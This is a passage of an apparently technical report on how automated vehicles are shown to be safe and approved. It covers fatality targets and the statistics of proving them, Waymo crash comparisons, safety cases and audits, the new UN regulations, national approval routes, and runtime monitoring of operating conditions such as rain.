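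A fuller amendment to the same paragraph of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general, technology-neutral concept. Manufacturers could combine several approaches, and authorities would not presume that any one is better than the others. Data on a whole population of drivers would need appropriate selection and processing, which presumably includes deciding how to handle data from drunk drivers.

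This flexibility suits systems that differ widely, but it can let a manufacturer's assumptions decide the result. At 20 km/h, a reference driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 8.1 m, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 10.9 m. If the shuttle hits a pedestrian who comes into view 9 m ahead, it has done worse than the quicker driver, but perhaps no worse than the slower one. An authority can guard against this by asking for the result at several reaction times.

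### The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

A numerical risk target avoids the need to choose which human driver to use as the benchmark. In a footnote to its 2022 regulation, the European Commission suggests that 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, "could be considered" for bringing an automated driving system to market. It bases the figure on EU crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is not a legal limit, and a manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar services.

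Measuring risk per hour favours slow vehicles. A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres at 15 km/h, but 1.7 at 60 km/h. Over the same trip, a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h that just meets the hourly figure therefore carries four times the risk of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h that also just meets it. The figure is also an average over very different vehicles, so an authority must still decide whether it suits a campus minibus.

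### How long without a death?

Suppose deaths happen independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, the vehicle must run for so long without a death that a system at that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours of operation without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

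A small service that covers 1,000 km a week at an assumed 15 km/h runs for about 67 hours a week, or 3,500 hours a year. At that rate, it would need roughly 8,600 years to accumulate 30 million hours of operation. A hundred such services would need about 86 years, provided they all used the same vehicle and software in equivalent conditions.

A pilot of this size cannot show that a vehicle meets a fatality target. A year without a death shows only that the fatality rate is probably below 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 8,600 times the EU figure. Even a shuttle with a fatality rate 1,000 times the EU figure would have a 71% chance of completing the year without a death.

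A year-long pilot can provide strong evidence that a shuttle misses its safety target. If the target is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle that just meets it has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of a death during the year. A single death would therefore cast serious doubt on whether the shuttle meets the target, unless investigators found that it did not contribute to the death. A pilot can also measure frequent events well. If the shuttle makes 200 safe stops in the year, the operator knows their rate to within about 14%. If no passenger falls during the year, falls probably happen less than once in 1,200 hours. The pilot may also reveal hazards missing from the scenarios.

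### From the mileage argument to fleet records

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, made a similar calculation from the American death rate per mile. They found that self-driving vehicles would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than the average driver. That would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of non-stop driving. No developer had driven anywhere near that far, so the calculation became a standard argument that test driving alone could not prove safety before release.

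By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The argument still applies to a new entrant, but collecting fleet data on this scale is now possible. Waymo still considers its mileage too low for a separate statistical test of deaths. The RAND figure also assumes a record with no deaths, but *Data*, a news report from Tucson, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle.

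Less severe crashes are common enough to compare:

| Comparison | Outcome | Driverless crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | Crash that a person would report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
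| | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals for Waymo are calculated from its counts of about 183, 80 and 3 crashes and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark. The last interval is wide because it is based on only three crashes.

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers on surface streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and the reduction is still 74%.

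Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, including those marked "maybe". The judgement is subjective, but counting the doubtful cases raises the robotaxis' crash rate, so subjectivity is unlikely to explain the lower rate. Both studies depend on the mileage that Waymo publishes.

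The two comparisons agree, which is good evidence that these cars, in these places, injure fewer people than current traffic does. They do not show that the cars match a careful driver, because both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which used insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims for the robotaxis were 90% lower than for recent human-driven models and 92% lower than for all cars, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

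Empty cars explain some of the drop in injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 driverless-car crashes they counted, which left fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

Small counts still limit what these studies can show about particular groups. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, based on three crashes. Waymo's larger record has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, 86% fewer than the 65 expected. Fatal crashes are even rarer. At the human rate in the IIHS data, about 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles, so there was a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if the robotaxis had been no safer than people.

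### Why a record does not transfer

A fleet's crash rate depends on how often the fleet meets each condition, just as the shuttle's failure rate depended on how often the weather was wet or dry. A new ODD changes that mix and can add conditions for which nobody has measured a crash rate. Results varied even among places where Waymo already operated. Teoh and colleagues found that its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes. They warn that their results may not apply to new locations or to other companies.

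Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities have little snow, so its 271 million miles provide no evidence about driving on freeways or in snow. The company also found a weakness that its crash rate did not reveal. According to the Tucson report *Data*, Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no construction-site crashes in Phoenix.

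Software changes cause the same difficulty within one ODD. Waymo pools the mileage from all its releases because splitting it would leave too few crashes in each part. Suppose a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 200 million miles, and an update then doubles the rate. After another 10 million miles, the pooled rate would have risen only to 0.63. A pooled record therefore cannot establish that the latest release is safe, although recent miles make up a large part of Waymo's record. In Phoenix, its total grew from 68.6 million miles at the end of 2025 to 92.1 million six months later.

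Other companies' records are harder to use because US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers figures for driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less than people do, because a type of crash can become a larger share of the total while becoming rarer. For example, front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile than the benchmark.

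A fleet record is also available too late to justify the release that produced it. Waymo (2026) describes a formal safety review before deployment, with its own acceptance criteria. The crash comparisons are then used to check whether that review worked. A manufacturer without a fleet has only pre-release evidence and needs some way to support a claim about rare events with it.

### Counting less severe events

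One way to shorten testing is to measure how often a frequent event happens and infer the rate of a rare one. Suppose one emergency stop in 1,000 ends in an injury, and one injury in 100 is fatal. Deaths are then 100,000 times rarer than emergency stops, so a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows one emergency stop per 100 hours. The pilot shuttle could demonstrate that rate with 300 hours free of emergency stops, which would take four and a half weeks instead of 8,600 years.

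The result depends on the two ratios. If one emergency stop in 1,000 is fatal, the same 300 hours support a limit of only 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour. Ratios taken from human driving may not apply to an automated system, which makes different mistakes. Waymo's human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or death, while its own cars had 61. This difference favours the robotaxis, but it rests on three serious crashes. A system that rarely braked hard because it failed to notice pedestrians would have few emergency stops but many deaths per stop.

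Frequent events are therefore most useful when engineers can explain how these events lead to harm and can check how often each step leads to the next. For the shuttle, engineers might measure how often it detects a pedestrian late, then simulate how many of those encounters would have ended in a collision and at what speed.

### Widening exposure in stages

A developer can also limit the harm an unproven system could do. The shuttle might start with a safety operator on board, then run without one at 10 km/h on a quiet part of the loop, and later at full speed among lunchtime crowds. Waymo's growth followed this pattern on a larger scale. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues.

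Each stage provides only weak evidence that the next will be safe. After *T* hours without a serious injury, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/*T*. If the true rate is at that bound, another stage of the same length will bring three serious injuries on average. Early results also apply to later stages only if the conditions are similar, and developers deliberately begin with easy conditions. When a supervising operator brakes, nobody sees what the shuttle would have done, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation.

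Delaying approval can also cause harm. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing systems only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but it doesn't help an authority that cannot yet tell whether a system is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than people. Approving such a system in small stages at least limits the harm from a mistake.

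### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian methods

Before a vehicle carries passengers, an assessor already has track tests, simulations, design analysis and perhaps the record of an earlier version. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the new driving record, but the result depends on a full prior probability distribution for the crash rate, and few assessors could defend one.

Conservative Bayesian methods ask for less. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the true rate is no higher than some value *ε*, which is better than the required rate *p*. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement:

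1. It places the whole of *θ* at *ε*, the highest rate that the statement allows.
2. It places the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, where the system fails the requirement but is hardest to tell from one that passes.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to *T* hours without a death. The confidence that the system meets *p* is then at least

*θ*e^(−*εT*) / (*θ*e^(−*εT*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pT*)).

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the shuttle is ten times better than the EU figure, so *θ* = 0.9, *ε* = 10⁻⁸ and *p* = 10⁻⁷. Reaching 95% confidence takes 8.3 million hours without a death, compared with 30 million from driving alone. The small pilot would still need 2,400 years to log those hours. A year of driving raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 90.003%. If the assessor claims only that the shuttle meets the target, with no margin, then *ε* equals *p* and no amount of driving raises the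 guaranteed confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the software and conditions stay the same. After an update or a change of route, the assessor has to decide how much of the old record still counts. Insurers have long handled thin data with credibility weighting, which blends a new record with an older or broader one and gives the new one more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to changes of ODD. If an earlier version had run for 20 million hours without a death and the assessor counted each hour as a tenth of an hour, the old record would contribute 2 million of the 30 million hours required. Because no formula can justify the choice of a tenth, the assessor needs an engineering argument about what changed and which of the old results the change could affect.

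## How evidence becomes an approval

An approval authority has to know how a manufacturer's track results, simulations and driving record support the claim that the vehicle is safe. The manufacturer explains this in a safety case. Under the new UN rules, the authority reviews the safety case and also audits the manufacturer.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians". No single test could support such a broad claim, so the manufacturer divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support. Each claim must hold under specified conditions, called its context, most of which the ODD defines. An argument then explains why the evidence shows that the claim is true. A good safety case also records unresolved doubts, called defeaters, which are reasons the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

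For the campus shuttle, one small part of the safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 20 km/h, the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian who comes into view 9 m ahead |
| Context | The ODD, which allows 20 km/h on the campus loop in rain of up to 2.5 mm/h |
| Argument | The simulated shuttle stops in 8.1 m. The real one stops at most 0.7 m later, so it needs no more than 8.8 m |
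| Evidence | The simulation records, and 20 track runs that compare the simulator with the real shuttle |
| Open doubt | The track was dry in all 20 runs |

The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence doesn't cover every condition the ODD allows. The shuttle may drive at 20 km/h in light rain, and nobody has measured its braking on a wet road. If a wet surface reduced braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the shuttle would need 8.6 m to stop, or 9.3 m with the same margin, and could hit the pedestrian. The manufacturer can repeat the runs on a wet track or narrow the ODD so that the shuttle never exceeds 10 km/h in rain.

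The narrow claims must also together establish the broad one. This fragment covers a pedestrian who appears at 9 m, so another claim must cover people who appear closer. That claim could be that the shuttle passes parked vans at no more than 10 km/h, from which it can make an emergency stop in 3.4 m. If the manufacturer later adds snow to the ODD, the context of all these claims changes, and its engineers must recheck each argument.

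UL 4600, a standard that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It consists largely of topics and common mistakes that the manufacturer has to address or explain why they don't apply. It calls for an independent assessment of the safety case and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. It doesn't prescribe a road test or set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A manufacturer that follows it is less likely to overlook a hazard, but two manufacturers could both comply even if one's vehicles were much less safe than the other's.

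### Auditing the company

A safety case describes one version of a product, but the company will change that product many times. The UN rules therefore also require a safety management system, which is the set of processes a company uses to find hazards, make safety decisions and control changes. An auditor could pick a past software update to the shuttle and ask who approved it, which tests the engineers repeated and why they thought the other results still applied. If nobody at the company can answer, the authority has reason to worry about the next update, even if the current version is good.

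Under the draft UN guidance, the authority or its technical service checks the company's safety policy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the policy should set out principles and objectives, recognise the risks of automated driving throughout the product's life, and state who is responsible for safety. The authority also looks for evidence of commitment and for ways of involving staff in a safety culture. The audit also covers the qualifications of people whose decisions affect safety.

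Some of the edits that delegates proposed to this guidance would make the audit easier to pass with documents alone. One replaces the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training with a question about the "existence and maintenance" of training plans, but a company can have a plan that nobody follows. Another changes "effective communication channels" to "communication channels". Delegates were partly trying to streamline the text, and an auditor cannot easily measure whether a channel is effective.

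Companies also change after the audit. AAMVA (2026), the association of US state vehicle administrators, therefore suggests that regulators consider periodic audits or renewals instead of a single review at first certification.

### Two UN instruments and their dates

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two sets of rules, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which share a technical foundation but belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's type approvals. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and serves as a template that each country decides whether and how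 to use. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, adds that each party is expected to start incorporating some or all of a GTR into its own rules, or to tell the UN forum why it cannot.

Published dates for entry into force disagree. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month after the vote, while CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association, gave late 2026 or early 2027. The two instruments need separate answers:

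| Document | Stage reached | Date that matters |
|---|---|---|
| GTR No. 26 | Established in June 2026 | Binds manufacturers only when a country puts it into national law |
| Regulation No. 185 | Sent to the treaty's parties on 30 July 2026 | 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
| Guidance for both | Draft | Possible adoption in March 2027 |

The first row follows the UN secretariat's note, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). According to the United Nations treaty notice, Regulation No. 185 enters into force on the day it counts as adopted, once the six months for objections have passed. An earlier regulation on automated lane keeping followed the same timetable. The United Nations notified the parties on 22 July 2020, and the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021. A party that objects to Regulation No. 185, or gives notice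 that it will not yet apply it, is not bound by it on the first day, even if it enters into force for the other parties.

The regulation may therefore take effect before its guidance is final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that some countries wanted to finish the guidance early, while others feared that a new timetable would jeopardise their national consultations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes the draft as a table with the legal text beside explanations and examples. The draft adds no obligations. An authority that receives an application in February 2027 will have to interpret the regulation with only the draft to guide it.

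### What the applicant submits and the authority checks

Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles from light quadricycles to buses and lorries, so it could apply to a small shuttle. The manufacturer documents its safety management system and safety case, describes the ODD, supplies results from simulation, track tests and road tests, and shows that it can monitor the vehicle after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

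The authority reviews the argument and can run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises wording that the European Commission proposed for the guidance. Under this wording, the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system's description, safety concept and safety case claims. The tests may be virtual and may fall inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor who read the shuttle fragment would probably ask for a test on a wet track.

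Other proposals for the guidance concern how to judge the evidence. The Commission wants coverage assessed by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together, because none is enough alone. SAE International proposed requiring a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision involving the ADS in its road tests or in confirmatory tests. If the ADS helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

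The UN rules are less developed on how to describe an ODD. Manufacturers must define it, but the drafting group lists a taxonomy for ODD descriptions among the subjects missing from the first version. Two companies could therefore organise the same ODD differently, and a country that recognises a foreign approval could find the two descriptions hard to compare. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed that the guidance refer to dependencies between attributes "and their respective values". Under that wording, the shuttle's manufacturer would describe how its speed limit depends on the rate of rain, not just that the two are related.

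The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers and technology companies, sees little benefit in requirements beyond ISO 34503. It argues that manufacturers already have a reason to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition gives them more conditions to validate. That incentive works only if the authority requires evidence for everything the definition includes.

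In September 2026, after the vote, the UK raised a more basic problem with Regulation No. 185. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK listed requirements with no specific provision for assessing them and assessments with no matching requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment chapter. Until delegates settle this, two authorities could check different things and both believe they had applied the regulation.

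Those differences matter because an approval granted in one country can apply in others. When Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities would extend to countries receiving an approved vehicle, the UK's delegate answered that they belong only to the authority that grants the approval. A country that thinks the granting authority was lenient cannot use those powers to make its own assessment of the vehicle.

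The UK and its vehicle certification agency have also raised the idea of approving an ADS as a separate technical unit, as authorities do with lamps or tyres. A supplier could then fit the same system to several makes of shuttle without repeating the whole assessment. The UK and the agency noted that legal responsibility could become unclear and that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle's manufacturer. The braking fragment shows another difficulty, because stopping distance depends on the shuttle as well as the software.

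### Systems that learn after approval

A vehicle that kept learning on the road would soon differ from the one the authority had assessed. According to a draft UN paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, regulated vehicle safety systems do not learn incrementally while in use. The company may retrain the model, but the result is a new version, which must be validated, verified and assessed again, and released under the UN regulation on software updates.

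This continues a position that the UN forum took in June 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) records the forum's recommendation that AI software updates must not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. It is difficult to judge whether a change is significant. Suppose engineers retrain the shuttle's model, intending only to make it recognise electric scooters. Retraining can also alter how well the model recognises pedestrians in rain, so the engineers cannot tell whether the change is significant until they have repeated other tests.

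In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages AI, including its data, training and control of changes, instead of reapproving model updates. This would let companies fix faults quickly. But approval would depend much more on the audit, and a company with sound procedures can still release a bad model.

Japan raised the related problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. The safety case for such a system also can't use a common structure with separate arguments and evidence for each step, for example detecting a pedestrian and deciding to brake. Japan suggested that delegates identify the problems before writing special requirements.

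### Who sets the ODD and who can refuse

National systems differ less in who proposes the ODD than in who can stop a vehicle or a service:

| Route | Who sets the ODD | Who can refuse the vehicle | Who can refuse the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Manufacturer | The national type-approval authority that handles the application | Member States and, where national law allows, local authorities |
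| Britain's passenger permits | Developer, but ministers fix the permitted areas and conditions | Ministers, when they decide on the permit | Ministers, and local bodies whose consent the law requires |
| China | Manufacturer, within the national standard | Industry ministry | City authorities that license services |
| United States | Manufacturer | Usually nobody in advance | States and, in some places, cities |

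Regulation 2022/1426 remains the EU route to approval, with the amendment the Commission signed on 3 March 2026 (published on EUR-Lex). The manufacturer must make a credible safety argument and also pass the minimum list of physical tests, so a good argument cannot make up for a failed cut-in test.

It is not yet clear how Regulation No. 185 will fit into EU law, which can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). Inside Global Tech expects approval under the new regulation to become necessary for selling vehicles at Level 3 and above. If the EU made it an alternative instead, manufacturers could choose either route, and some would presumably prefer the one with fewer prescribed tests.

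**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a permit for automated passenger services. Operators can use it from 2026, before the Act's full system for authorising self-driving vehicles is in place. A permit covers a service, which may be a trial, and specifies the areas, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. Ministers need the local licensing authority's consent to permit a service that resembles a taxi or private-hire service. For a service that resembles a bus, they need the consent of the franchising body where one controls the buses. They must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities, but neither can veto a permit. The power of local bodies to refuse therefore depends on the kind of service rather than on the difficulty of the roads.

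China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries. GlobalAutoRegs gives its publication date as 30 July 2026. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions.

Its stopping rules show the difference. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Nobody can reactivate the system until the powertrain has been restarted. These rules are easier to check than a general duty to stop safely, but they suit some designs better than others, since a shuttle on a single-lane track cannot change lanes.

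In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA mostly acts later, by investigating defects. No federal safety rule specifically governs automated driving, so NHTSA has no general power to reject an ODD before launch. It can refuse to exempt a vehicle that does not meet an existing standard, such as one without manual controls. States can require their own permits, as California does. In a survey of 2,130 adults by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), 52% wanted local government to keep its power over whether and how automated vehicles use local roads, and 21% did not.

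NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year, then release draft chapters one by one and combine them. The 15 possible chapters include the safety case, the safety management system, remote assistance and work zones. None has the ODD in its title, although several would be hard to write without it. Because the guidance is voluntary, a company could ignore it and still launch its vehicles.

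### An ODD defined by place or by characteristics

EU law lists geographical area only "if applicable", so an ODD need not name places. In an addendum to its guidance, drafted with national and industry experts, the Joint Research Centre (2025) interprets the law as allowing a manufacturer to define the ODD by listing areas or routes, or by characteristics such as road type, gradient and traffic.

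Suppose a second university wants the campus shuttle. If the approved ODD names the first university's loop, the manufacturer has to amend the type approval to add the new route. If the ODD instead allows private single-lane roads with gradients up to 8% and visible edge lines, the second campus may already qualify.

A place-based ODD is easier to check and lets the authority consider each new site, but every expansion needs more paperwork. A characteristics-based ODD lets a service spread quickly, but it can miss hazards that its list of characteristics leaves out. The shuttle's table, for instance, omits parked vans. If the second campus has delivery vans along the whole loop and the first had few, the new site could match every row of the table and still be much more dangerous. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by surveying each site and comparing it with the places where it collected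 its evidence.

The Joint Research Centre also divides the work between authorities. A local authority may judge the service, including its stops, its hours and its effect on traffic, but should not repeat the assessment of the vehicle. This is sensible where a city would otherwise repeat braking tests that the design had already passed. The division is harder to apply when a local fact affects safety. If the new route crosses a tramway and the ODD excludes trams, the city can reject the route by comparing it with the approved conditions, without reassessing the vehicle. If the ODD includes trams and the city doubts the evidence, it is questioning the approval itself, and would do better to send its concern to the authority that granted the approval.

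Even for the first kind of check, a city needs to know the specific limits of the ODD. It cannot compare a route with a phrase as vague as "suitable urban roads", and it may not see the limits at all if the manufacturer treats the full ODD as confidential. AAMVA wants manufacturers to explain limits on geography, road type and weather clearly to police and the public as well as to regulators. In the EU, a city with power over local transport could still refuse a service for reasons that the Joint Research Centre would consider duplication.

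### Persuasive paperwork and vague pass marks

The manufacturer chooses the claims in its safety case and collects most of the evidence, so the case can be convincing even if the vehicle is dangerous. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case risks becoming a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. This warning applies most to the United States, where companies certify themselves. Under type approval, an authority reads the safety case, but it may lack the staff or knowledge to notice what is missing.

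The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. He also criticised the independent adviser. One disaster does not show how common such failures are, but it shows that appointing an independent reviewer is not enough.

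The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, supported adoption of the GTR but objected to its pass marks. It argued that nobody can currently quantify the standard of a competent and careful driver, and that the rules include no threshold for "sufficient" validation and no method for judging a "behavioral competency". Part of this objection comes from US law, which requires federal standards to be objective because companies certify themselves and have to work out on their own whether they comply. A European authority can use its judgement, though the mismatches the UK found suggest that vague requirements cause problems there too.

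Defenders of safety cases reply that fixed tests have worse problems. A manufacturer can tune a vehicle to a published test, as the PRISSMA researchers expected AI developers to do. A list of tests also can't cover every condition in an ODD, as the German study of aircraft collision avoidance illustrates. Someone has to argue from the tested conditions to the untested ones, and a safety case at least lets others challenge that argument.

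This reply shows that fixed tests alone are not enough, but it does not justify vague pass marks. A safety case can include numerical limits that the manufacturer commits to before it sees the results. For example, the manufacturer might promise that the shuttle will stop at least 0.5 m short of the pedestrian in every wet run. The authority can then choose the day, the depth of water and the pedestrian's speed without telling the manufacturer in advance, so that the company cannot rehearse the exact test.

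Independent review is harder to arrange. AAMVA wants third parties to examine safety cases and manufacturers to publish summaries without revealing confidential information. The Alliance doubts that outside testers are technically able to judge performance across complex traffic, and argues that reviews of a company's processes depend too much on the reviewer's judgement. These are real limits, but the manufacturer's own reviewers also rely on judgement and have more to gain from a favourable finding.

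Published summaries would be most useful if they included unresolved doubts about the evidence. For example, a university that knew the shuttle's brakes had been tested only on a dry track could keep the shuttle in the depot on wet days until wet-track tests were done.

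## Detecting departures from the approved conditions

A university can keep its shuttle in the depot when the forecast is for heavy rain, but forecasts are sometimes wrong. Once the shuttle is on the road, its ADS has to notice that a condition is approaching its limit. It repeats the same steps throughout the trip:

1. Measure the condition.
2. Compare the measurement with the limit.
3. Predict whether the condition will cross the limit before the vehicle reaches a good place to stop.
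4. If so, slow down, end the trip early or make a safe stop.
5. Resume only after checks.

For the last step, the European Commission requires confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone. The confirmation can come from the vehicle's self-checks, an operator or both.

### Rain on the campus loop

The campus shuttle slows to 10 km/h when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h, ends its trip at the next stop at 4 mm/h, and makes a safe stop above 5 mm/h. Suppose rain begins at noon and grows heavier by 0.5 mm/h every minute. The gauge gives a one-minute mean, which lags 30 seconds behind steadily rising rain. The reading takes another 10 seconds to reach the shuttle, so the shuttle acts on a figure 40 seconds old.

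| Reading | When the shuttle receives it | Actual rain by then | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm/h | 12:05:40 | 2.8 mm/h | Slows to 10 km/h |
| 4 mm/h | 12:08:40 | 4.3 mm/h | Heads for the next stop |
| 5 mm/h | 12:10:40 | 5.3 mm/h | Makes a safe stop |

The shuttle covers 333 m in the two minutes between the last two readings. The stops are 400 m apart, so if it had just passed one at 12:08:40, it would halt 67 m short of the next. By then it would have spent 40 seconds outside its ODD, because the rain actually reached 5 mm/h at 12:10:00.

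A prediction solves both problems. If *r* is the latest reading, *g* the rate at which the rain is increasing, *d* the delay and *T* the time to the next stop, the rain on arrival will be about

*r* + *g*(*d* + *T*).

The shuttle should leave a stop only if the rainfall predicted for its arrival is no more than 5 mm/h. With *g* = 0.5 mm/h per minute, *d* = 40 seconds and *T* = 144 seconds, the rainfall will increase by 1.53 mm/h before the shuttle arrives, so it should not leave at a reading above 3.46 mm/h. The original threshold of 4 mm/h is low enough only if the rainfall increases by less than a third of a millimetre per hour each minute. A cloudburst would also make the prediction wrong, so the shuttle still needs the safe stop.

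Under EU law, a remote operator may ask a halted vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, if this is safe. This could help passengers stranded 67 m from a stop. The ADS would still do the driving, and the trip would take about 40 seconds at the maximum speed.

Under a separate rule for resuming, the shuttle can restart only after the reading has stayed below 3 mm/h for ten minutes. This prevents it from repeatedly stopping and starting if the rain wavers between 4.8 and 5.2 mm/h for a quarter of an hour. If the rain then eases from 5 mm/h by 0.5 mm/h a minute, the reading falls below 3 mm/h after 4 minutes 40 seconds, and the shuttle can restart ten minutes later. By then the road has had almost five minutes without rain. A shorter wait would restore the service sooner but cause more interruptions on showery days.

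### Conditions that no instrument measures

Speed, position and rain are fairly easy to monitor because engineers can test each instrument against a better one. No instrument measures whether an object is unfamiliar or whether people are behaving oddly. The ADS has to infer such conditions from indirect signs:

- **Disagreement between sensors.** The laser scanner detects something solid where the camera finds an empty road.
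- **Unstable labels.** The software keeps changing its mind about what an object is, as it did before the fatal collision in Tempe.
- **Failed predictions.** The software expects a group of students to stay on the pavement, but they run into the road because a fire alarm has gone off.
- **Uncertainty in the model.** Engineers run the neural network several times on the same image, switching off a random selection of its units each time. Widely different answers suggest that the network is unsure. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.

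None of these signs is conclusive. A network can give the same wrong answer on every run, so one that labels street art as a bus may show little uncertainty.

### Combining the weather with the model's uncertainty

The weather affects how far an ADS can trust its own perception, so it makes sense to monitor the two together. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a way to do this. Their test case is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving, even if other objects hide the person at first. The method has five steps:

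1. List what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions on which each ability depends, such as fog, light and the angle of the sun.
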